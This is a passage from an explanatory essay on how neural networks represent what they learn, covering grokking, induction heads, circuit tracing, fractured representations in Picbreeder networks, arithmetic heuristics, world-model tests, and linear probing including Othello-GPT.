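The algorithm therefore formed gradually, well before the jump in accuracy. During the second phase, someone who tested only the network's answers would have concluded that it was still only memorising. Accuracy on new pairs rose only once the memorised answers had faded, because until then they interfered with the algorithm's answers.

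The memorised answers already fitted the training data, so something other than the data must have driven the change. The researchers attribute it to weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The algorithm gets the training pairs right with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay gradually removes the memorised answers. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay, and didn't happen at all without weight decay or a similar penalty. When the researchers trained on enough of the pairs, the delay disappeared and the loss on training pairs and new pairs fell together.

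The lookup table and the rule were both correct descriptions of this network, at different times. The result depended on a weight penalty and a task with one compact rule that covers every case. Nanda and colleagues caution that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on this task.

### Training as a search for short programs

Zach Furman, who researches the theory of deep learning, generalises from cases like these in the essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*. Furman hypothesises that deep learning works because training finds something like short programs, built from simple reusable parts, that explain the data. This idea is modelled on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction,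 but Furman suggests that gradient descent approximates it by building up a program gradually instead of searching through a list of candidates.

A commenter who had studied program synthesis objected that programs are just fancy curves, so the hypothesis has little content. Furman replied that searching for programs is only one kind of curve fitting. Fitting polynomials, for example, fixes the form of the answer in advance. A deep network can represent almost any efficient computation, including a table of its training data, and Furman wants to explain why training so often finds something better than a table.

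Another commenter pointed out that a neural network is already a program, and that all networks with the same number of weights are equally long programs. On this view, the hypothesis should be about simple functions, meaning simple relations between inputs and outputs. If a lookup table and the dial algorithm gave the same answer for every pair, they would generalise equally well.

Furman replied that there is a layer between the weights and the function, the "effective program". Furman compared the network to a reprogrammable chip, where every configuration file has the same length but some files set up much simpler circuits than others. Two networks can give identical answers and still change differently under further training, because gradient descent acts on the weights. The addition network shows why this layer matters. It could get the training pairs right in two ways, and weight decay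 favoured one of them.

But nobody has yet defined an effective program precisely enough to measure its length. Furman hopes that singular learning theory will help. This branch of mathematics offers a way to measure, roughly, how much a network's weights can vary without making its answers worse. A solution is simpler, in this sense, if its weights don't have to be set as exactly. Without a precise definition, the hypothesis is hard to test on a large model.

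Gradient descent also misses some very short programs. Suppose each input is a row of 100 random bits, and the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of ten particular bits are 1. This is a parity function, which *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) calls a well-known candidate for something other algorithms can learn efficiently but deep learning can't. Ordinary algebra can identify the ten bits from little more than 100 examples. But someone who knows only nine of them still can't predict the answer better than chance, so gradient descent has almost no partial progress to build on. One commenter notes that simple networks need about nᵏ steps to find k bits among n, which is 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, in this example.

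Furman accepts this and adds another example. Cryptographers use short programs whose output looks random, and if training could learn them quickly, it would break the cryptography. The narrower hypothesis should therefore be that training favours short programs it can reach through a series of small improvements. Even that may not be enough, since one commenter points out that architecture and tricks such as altering the training images also affect how well networks generalise. A general preference for simplicity wouldn't explain why networks need this help.

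### Mechanisms in language models

Language models contain at least some mechanisms that people can describe as rules. The best known is the induction head, an attention unit that continues a pattern from earlier in the text (researchers call attention units "heads"). If a story mentions Velda Crane and later contains the word "Velda" again, an induction head makes "Crane" a more likely next word. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) illustrates the circuit in a transformer with two layers:

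1. In the first layer, a head adds to each token's stream a record of the token before it. The stream for "Crane" now records that "Velda" came before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head looks for a stream whose record matches the current token, "Velda". It finds "Crane" and raises the probability of that word.

The same steps work for names that never appeared in the training data, which a table of stored phrases couldn't cover.

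*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much models rely on induction heads to predict artificial sequences of tokens. When the researchers switched off these heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference.

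Researchers had also proposed induction heads as the main way language models pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that function-vector heads, which encode the task itself, matter more for this. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same in three models, but also that induction heads eventually matter more for predicting tokens later in a text. Induction heads are a real mechanism, but they explain less of the models' behaviour than the early researchers thought.

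*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing computations in larger models. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of a model's feed-forward layers from a small number of active features. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, then drew these contributions as an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led to the answer. Because the graph describes a substitute for the model, they tested it by suppressing or swapping features in the original.

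The best substitute for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases. Researchers correct the substitute's errors for each prompt they study, but they can't interpret the corrections. The graphs show what information attention moves between tokens, but not why attention moves it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was then offering to customers. When the model adds 36 and 59, one feature on the path for the last digit responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. In effect, the model has memorised the addition table for single digits.

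The model uses this small table in many other contexts. The same feature was active in a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The table is therefore part of a procedure that works on very different texts.

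The model can also use two methods at once. When it names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows both the two-step path through Texas and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as existence proofs. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes. Even in these cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Readable mechanisms can therefore arise in a commercial model trained in the ordinary way, but we can't tell from examples selected for success whether such mechanisms are typical.

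When the method fails to find features, the result is also hard to interpret. In about half the rhyming poems they examined, the researchers found features for the rhyming word active before the model began the line, and changing such features could change the whole line. In the other poems, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or it may have planned it in a way that the method couldn't detect.

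## The view that the structure is partial and broken into pieces

A program can give all the right answers and still be badly written. A programmer might copy the code for adding up prices into ten files, with small changes in each, instead of writing it once and reusing it. The program's users wouldn't notice, but anyone who wanted to change how it adds up prices would have to find and edit all ten copies.

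Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that ordinary training leaves large networks in a similar state, which they call a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network splits one concept into separate pieces that do the same job in different contexts, such as one mechanism for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. In an image generator, for example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.

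The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each concept and keeps independent concepts separate. Kumar and colleagues treat this as an ideal that networks may never fully reach. They challenge the assumption that a network's internal organisation must be improving if its performance is.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Their main evidence comes from very small networks, each of which draws a single picture. The network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns three numbers that specify a colour. Running it on every pixel of a 256 × 256 grid produces the picture.

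Each neuron also produces one number per pixel, and colouring every pixel by that number gives a picture of the neuron's response to every input on the grid. This is impossible for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs. Kumar and colleagues therefore compare the finished picture to everything a language model can do, rather than to a single answer.

These networks can produce symmetry cheaply. Some of their neurons compute

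2e^(−x²) − 1

where x is the horizontal position, measured from the centre. This gives 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so the neuron's picture has matching left and right halves. Later neurons that build only on symmetric patterns produce symmetric patterns too. A network can therefore store half a face and get the other half for free.

The tidy networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. The software made altered copies of the networks that generated them, changing weights and sometimes adding neurons or connections, and showed the user the resulting pictures. Users had no set goal, and they could publish a picture for others to continue from. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

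Kumar and colleagues rewired the skull's network into ordinary layers, without changing what it computes, because gradient descent had failed in all three attempts on the original design. They then gave a second network the same layered design but random starting weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, its skull looked the same as the first network's.

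In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the neurons' pictures from the early layers on, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network uses only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network's neurons, by contrast, show irregular patches of fine detail, and the two halves of the picture match only at the output, after 12 layers.

The researchers also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture, a test they call a weight sweep. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth and another makes it wink. In a network that draws an apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the gradient-trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the picture or changed several parts of it at once. The researchers selected the published examples, but they tried to show both kinds of network at their best and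 released all the sweeps.

The two skull networks illustrate Furman's point that networks with identical answers can still change differently under further training. To widen the skull's jaw, the Picbreeder network could adjust one mechanism, while the other network would have to learn the change separately on each side. No test of the picture itself would reveal this difference. Thomas (2025) makes the same argument theoretically in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, saying that different internal mechanisms can agree on everything an observer can measure from outside, so such tests cannot detect mistakes in the mechanisms.

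Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning explains much of the difference. Symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36 of the skull's ancestry, well before any image resembled a skull, and later versions inherited it. Gradient descent instead fitted the network to the finished image from the start. They suspect that language models have a similar problem because they learn arithmetic and calculus at the same time. If a model needs some arithmetic for calculus before it has learned arithmetic in general, it may develop a separate version of arithmetic for calculus.

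Working towards a fixed target may be a bigger cause than gradient descent. In an earlier experiment, Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary method with a finished picture as a fixed target, and the resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures, but it aimed to recreate the conditions of the search, not the quality of the resulting networks, so it leaves open whether human taste was responsible for Picbreeder's tidy networks.

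### What one picture can show

The picture networks mix several activation functions, which is unusual. Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated the training with networks that use only the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The neurons' pictures were still disorganised. These networks could also have produced symmetry cheaply, since

max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) = |x|

takes two neurons and gives the same value on both sides of the centre.

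The trained skull might also be well organised along directions that don't line up with single neurons. The researchers checked the directions along which each layer's activations vary most and found only slightly more order. There are infinitely many other sets of directions, so they also varied weights along random ones. The Picbreeder skull still changed in sensible ways, while the trained skull still broke up.

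A harder problem is that each network learned only one picture. A network that draws the two halves of a skull separately can fit that picture as well as one that draws one half and mirrors it, and nothing in the training rewarded the shorter solution. A language model, by contrast, is trained on addition in many contexts, so a shared mechanism would save it a lot of capacity. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network that had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions, might at some point switch to a unified representation. They also accept that other designs or training methods might make representations less fragmented.

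Every target picture came from Picbreeder, so the researchers knew in advance that a tidy network could draw it. We don't know whether a tidy network could model English text, and some of the disorder inside a language model may reflect disorder in the language.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that gradient descent can do better even on single pictures. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) argues that it finds solutions built from reusable parts when the network's depth and number of connections fall within a narrow range. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the skull study, add a second network to the training in *Are UFOs Real?* (2026). This network is trained to compress each neuron's picture into two numbers and then redraw it. The main network learns both to draw the butterfly and to make its neurons' pictures easy to redraw.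 The second network updates only on the parts it already redraws well, so that it doesn't adapt to the messy ones.

In successful runs, the neurons' pictures were more symmetrical. But the results depended on the random starting weights, and the butterfly's body came out slightly worse. One version also produced many near-duplicate neurons. Kumar and colleagues count duplication as part of fracture, so tidy-looking neurons don't necessarily indicate a unified representation.

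For transformers, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) disputes the "entangled" half of the hypothesis. It proposes that when the data come from several independent parts, the model tracks each part along its own directions, at right angles to those of the other parts. With five independent dials of three positions each, treating every combination as a separate case takes 3⁵ = 243 dimensions. Tracking each dial separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10, because two probabilities for a dial determine the third. A model with limited dimensions would benefit from tracking the parts separately, but ordinary text may not divide so neatly into independent parts.

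### Why a patchwork might come first

The philosopher David Freeborn offers a more general explanation. Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, argues that a patchwork is the default result of training, for three reasons:

1. **Many patchworks fit.** A network can use different parts of itself for different regions of the input. Freeborn shows one that learned the surface of a doughnut from sample points. It built the surface out of small flat facets, with the hole in the right place, but such facets needn't encode the doughnut's curvature or symmetry.
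2. **Training finds them early.** Gradient descent makes small improvements, and a local fix is easier to reach than a rule that covers everything. Image networks, for instance, often rely on texture or background instead of an object's shape.
3. **They are stable.** Once a patchwork fits all the training data, the training objective gives the network no reason to reorganise.

According to Freeborn's conditionality thesis, a network generally needs both continuing pressure towards simplicity and a simple regularity in the data that it can represent in order to find a unified solution. Networks that learn modular addition have both, because weight decay supplies the pressure and the task follows one exact rule. Freeborn tentatively adds that giving each number its own symbol may help. The thesis predicts that adding parameters alone will tend to produce "a larger patchwork" rather than a unified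 solution.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often capture real regularities but unify them only weakly.

Sheppard and colleagues' experiments test the first condition. They trained transformers to divide modulo 97, using half of the 9,312 possible problems, and counted the steps until a model got at least 99 per cent of the other half right. The table gives the fastest version of each method.

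| Method | Median steps | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No added pressure | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and an untrained second network | 33,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Trained second network, no weight decay | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |
| Weight decay and a trained second network | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |

Pressure towards simple or regular activations clearly speeds up generalisation. But all eight runs in the first row generalised with no added pressure, although they took about 13 times as long as with weight decay. This contradicts Freeborn's claim that without weight decay the network would stay in its memorising phase indefinitely. Gradient descent's own bias towards simple solutions might have been enough, given time. In the third row, the second network learned nothing, which suggests that part of the benefit comes merely from forcing activations to vary in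 fewer ways.

Freeborn's third reason also fits small networks better than language models. A patchwork is stable once it fits the training data, but a large language model lacks the capacity to fit all of its data, so freeing up capacity still improves its predictions. Freeborn would answer that this pressure to use capacity efficiently isn't specific to arithmetic, which makes up a small part of ordinary text. If both points are right, models should unify their handling of subjects that appear constantly in their training data and leave rarer subjects in pieces. Kumar and colleagues expect something similar, and worry most about the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little text to learn from.

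### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Kumar and colleagues looked for signs of fracture in the answers of large models. GPT-3 (2020) correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but wrongly answered 10 every time when asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but failed to replace every second word in a sentence. It could also draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's.

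These examples are weak evidence because each task was attempted only three times, and a single shared mechanism can fail on the harder version of a task. For example, replacing "I" with "you" creates pressure to change "am" to "are", even though the instruction was to leave "am" alone. An error of this kind could be a sign of entanglement, but it doesn't require two separate replacement mechanisms.

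GPT-4 got the animals right. Kumar and colleagues say the model may have unified its counting, or may only have learned to cover more cases, as the trained skull does. That's a fair point, but by the same reasoning, wrong answers are only weak evidence of fracture. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell whether its counting is unified.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, with about 6 to 70 billion parameters, solve short arithmetic problems. By swapping activations between prompts, they found the parts of each model that affected its answers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to account for most of the behaviour. Many of these neurons followed a narrow rule, such as responding when a number in the problem falls within a certain range and slightly raising the probability of answers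 that would fit. Switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a particular problem caused many more mistakes than switching off the same number of other important neurons.

They called this a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of rough rules with no overall procedure. Freeborn sees it as the patchwork that the conditionality thesis predicts, and suggests that splitting numbers into several tokens makes it worse. But two of the four models are Llama 3 models, which read every whole number up to 999 as a single token, so splitting can't be the whole explanation.

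A bag of rules can still have a lot of structure. Suppose one set of neurons narrows the sum of 36 and 59 to between 88 and 97, and another set indicates that the answer ends in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the answer must be 95. The rule for last digits works for numbers of any size, so the combination has far more structure than a table of sums, though less than the single procedure for addition that children learn.

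Kumar and colleagues cite Claude 3.5 Haiku's similar method as evidence of fracture, but the example is mixed. The model uses the same last-digit feature for plain sums and journal dates, whereas fracture would mean having a different mechanism for each. Other researchers have found that some of the models Nikankin and colleagues studied encode numbers along a helix, which is hard to reconcile with a purely disorganised bag of heuristics.

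Narrow rules should fail when a problem departs from the usual pattern, and there is some evidence that they do. Kumar and colleagues cite experiments in which language models that handled ordinary arithmetic struggled in base 9, where 5 + 6 is written 12. Most people would struggle too, even though they know a general method for adding, so poor performance in base 9 doesn't show whether a model uses narrow rules or a general method.

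### Street maps and orbits

Kumar and colleagues suggest that bags of heuristics may explain why networks' internal models of the world are often incoherent. They cite *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, in which Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Given a starting point and a destination, the models almost always produced legal turns. The researchers asked whether those turns were consistent with any single street map.

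The researchers first tested whether a model allowed the same continuations after two routes that ended at the same junction. They then tested whether, when two routes ended at different junctions, it allowed some continuation after one that it rejected after the other. The models often failed. When the researchers drew the map implied by one model's routes, it included streets that don't exist, some of them passing over other streets or running in impossible directions. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors couldn't explain the result.

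The incoherence had practical effects. A model trained on the shortest routes reached its destination nearly every time, but when the researchers forced it off course at about 1 per cent of turns, its success rate fell to roughly two thirds. Models trained on random journeys coped with detours much better. Shortest routes rarely show how to recover from a wrong turn, so part of the failure came from the training data. But the impossible streets came from a model trained on random journeys, so more varied data didn't produce a correct map.

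Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Newton's law of gravitation explains such orbits with a single formula:

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The researchers trained the transformer a little further to predict forces, reasoning that this should be easy if it already represented orbits in Newton's terms. Its predictions were poor. The formulas that best described them looked nothing like Newton's law and differed between samples of solar systems.

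A network can predict an orbit without calculating forces. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a model that fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions can accurately predict its later ones. The transformer might have learned regularities of that kind. The experiment is good evidence that it didn't base its predictions on Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had no general method.

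The researchers also gave examples of forces to three general-purpose language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked them to predict more. These models' predictions didn't follow Newton's law either, although all three can state it when asked. One would expect a fractured representation to produce this gap between stating a law and applying it. But the models had to identify the law from numbers alone, with no mention of gravity, so they may have had a usable version of it and failed to identify that it applied.

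## Whether information found by a probe is information the network uses

Researchers can't determine what a model represents from its answers alone, so they also search its activations, often with a probe. Probes have recovered grammar, maps and board game positions from networks that weren't trained to produce them. Testing whether the networks use this information requires a different kind of experiment.

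### How a probe works

A linear probe predicts a property y of the input from the activations h₁ to hₙ at one layer, using a weighted sum:

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Researchers train the probe without changing the network. They run inputs with known properties through the network, record the activations, and choose the weights w and the constant b that best predict those properties.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and represents Cairo as (1, 1), Rome as (1, 2) and Oslo as (3, 3). Their latitudes are about 30, 42 and 60 degrees. A probe that multiplies the first activation by 3 and the second by 12, then adds 15, gets all three right. For Oslo, 3 × 3 + 12 × 3 + 15 = 60. But three adjustable numbers can fit any three latitudes, so only the probe's predictions for places left out of its training count as evidence. If the layer represents Paris as (2, 2), the probe predicts 45 degrees,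 and the true figure is about 49.

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, so researchers often penalise large weights as well. They minimise

Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

where i runs over the training inputs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They then score the probe on new inputs, often by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. When the property is a category, such as noun or verb, the probe computes a weighted sum for each category and picks the highest. A non-linear probe is a small neural network with neurons of its own, so it can detect properties that no weighted sum could.

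### Sentence trees and maps

One early success concerned grammar. A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the word "chef" is one link from "was". "Store" is four links away, although it stands right next to "was". Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix B that would make

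|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² = number of links between words i and j

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the words' vectors. Squared distances suit trees because of Pythagoras' theorem. If every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, two words four links apart are √4 = 2 apart, and the squared distance is 4. Joining the closest words then gives back the tree.

Hewitt and Manning found such a matrix for two early language models, ELMo and BERT, but not for simpler baselines. The match was only approximate. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post explaining the method, points out that some recovered trees attach "the" to a verb, which no parser would do. But subjects stayed close to their verbs even when several other nouns came between them.

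Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. With the largest model, R² was 0.91 for these places, 0.84 for the years historical figures died, and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City. Non-linear probes did hardly any better. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have the basic ingredients of a world model, but acknowledged that decoding alone doesn't show that a model uses them.

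### Whether the probe learns the task itself

A flexible probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun if the activations identify the word, even if the network doesn't represent parts of speech. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. Its probes used ELMo's activations to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each distinct word had a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled a verb. ELMo couldn't have learned these labels from English, so a probe could get them right only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

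| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the large non-linear probe was nearly as accurate on meaningless ones. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real labels is therefore weak evidence of what ELMo had learned. The linear probe also memorised a lot.

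*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks as unlike language and relatively trivial, because a word such as "love" always has the same label in the control task but can be a noun or a verb in English. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that looked the least selective when measured with control tasks, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to communicate the labels given the activations, so that a probe scores worse if it needs a lot of training data or a complicated rule.

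A good control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it answer directly. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better with the true labels than with the shuffled labels.

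### What the input already contains

Even a probe that memorises nothing may be extracting information that was already in the input. One check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's basic word vectors, and a linear probe on its activations identified 96.3 per cent of parts of speech, compared with 96.6 per cent for ELMo's second trained layer. By accuracy alone, training had added almost nothing. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising individual words.

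The world map raises a similar problem, because place names carry geographical information before a transformer processes them. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the experiment with static word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words each word tends to appear near. Averaging the vectors of the words in each place's name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with about 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Names of eastern places, for example, had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising". With a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, which distinguishes places that share a name, R² rose to 0.79. For year of death, these vectors did about as well as Llama 2.

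*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers the explanation that the distance between two places mostly determines how often their names appear together. Barenholtz's result means that a probe can recover much of the geography without a transformer's layered computation. It doesn't mean that the geography is an illusion, because static vectors also come from training on text.

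The high scores also exaggerate how detailed the map is. If a network represented only which country each place is in, a linear probe could learn every country's average coordinates, so the geography would come from the probe. Barenholtz calculated that this would give an R² of 0.96 or 0.97, which is higher than Llama 2's. Gurnee and Tegmark had anticipated the problem and trained probes with whole countries left out. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when a place's country was left out of training, which is still much better than chance.

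Barenholtz fitted probes with whole continents left out, and predictions from every representation were then worse than guessing the average. When the Americas were missing, half of the longitudes predicted from the smaller Llama 2 were wrong by more than 150 degrees. But this is a severe test for a linear probe. The Earth is round, and if the model's map curves too, a formula fitted to the other continents might not work for the Americas. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports signs that models represent longitude non-linearly.

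When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama 2's activations that a linear formula could predict from a place's country, a new probe could still partly order places within countries, with a correlation of about 0.5. The model therefore encodes more than a list of countries, but much less than a precise map.

### Carrying information without using it

In the example with Cairo and Oslo, the probe relies mainly on the second activation. Suppose every weight leading from that activation to the next layer is zero. The activation would then have no effect on the network's output, but the probe would score just as well.

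Real networks probably carry information they don't use, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and a word's identity alone determines its length, spelling and many other properties that a probe could learn to read. One problem listed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

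A causal intervention can test whether the network uses the information a probe finds. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model whose weights resembled their probe's direction for time. They gave the model prompts saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron's activation at different values. Changing the activation could change the predicted decade in all three cases.

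They also set the same neuron to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten predictions that worsened most. Only two of these were parts of dates. Seven were parts of titles, mostly of songs and albums. Predicting a title may depend on when the record came out, but the neuron might also do something else for text about music. The experiments show that the neuron affects predictions of dates, but not that representing time is its only or main function.

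### Othello-GPT

The most thorough test of this kind used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a single move can alter squares in many parts of the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, with a separate symbol for each square. It was given no information about the board, such as that C4 is next to C5, or about the colours of the discs. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a copy without any games that began at C5, one of the four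 possible opening moves. The copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent on sequences it had never seen, so memorised games can't explain the result.

Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Non-linear probes got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 25 per cent on an untrained network. Training had made the board easier to recover, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a non-linear probe, rather than the model, might be working out the board.

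To test whether the model used the board state found by the probe, the researchers kept the probe fixed and adjusted the model's activations by gradient descent until the probe's output changed the colour of one disc. They had to edit five layers in a row because later layers also used information that the first edit hadn't changed. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so the researchers could check whether the model's predictions matched the edited board. If that board had eight legal moves, they took the model's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

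When judged against the altered board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edits and 0.12 with them. Each wrong move counts as two errors, one for including an illegal move and one for leaving out the legal move it displaced, so the predictions were perfect in at least 94 per cent of cases.

The researchers also tried boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A table of known games would have no entry for such boards, so the network seems to work out legal moves from the board.

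### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes trained on these labels were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white.

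A short calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. To separate the two, a weighted sum am + bt + c would have to meet these conditions:

- For black discs, a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0. Adding these gives c > 0.
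- For white discs, a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0. Adding these gives c < 0.

No value of c satisfies both, so a linear probe can't get colour from m and t, even though it can read m directly. A probe may therefore fail only because the researchers chose labels that don't match the network's own.

The linear code also made the edits much simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into one's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc and reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. The edits no longer needed the non-linear probe, which removed the worry that the probe had been computing the board itself.

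Other researchers have repeated the basic result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes can read the board even from a one-layer network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that they all learned the board layout.

But the board representation doesn't account for everything the original network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves before the layer where the complete board became readable. Editing the board representation still changed the network's predictions late in the game, so it seems to use that representation alongside some simpler method.

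The results also depend on the training games. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 games between expert players, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Vafa and colleagues, who ran the Manhattan taxi experiment, found that a network trained on championship games was similarly incoherent. The network could accept a next move after one opening and reject the same move after another opening that led to the same board.

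Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on the network trained on random games can tell legal moves from illegal ones, and can tell which rule an illegal move breaks. They leave it to future work to test whether editing this information would change the network's moves, so it is not yet known whether the network uses it, whereas Othello-GPT does use the board that probes can decode from it.

### Probes outside their training data

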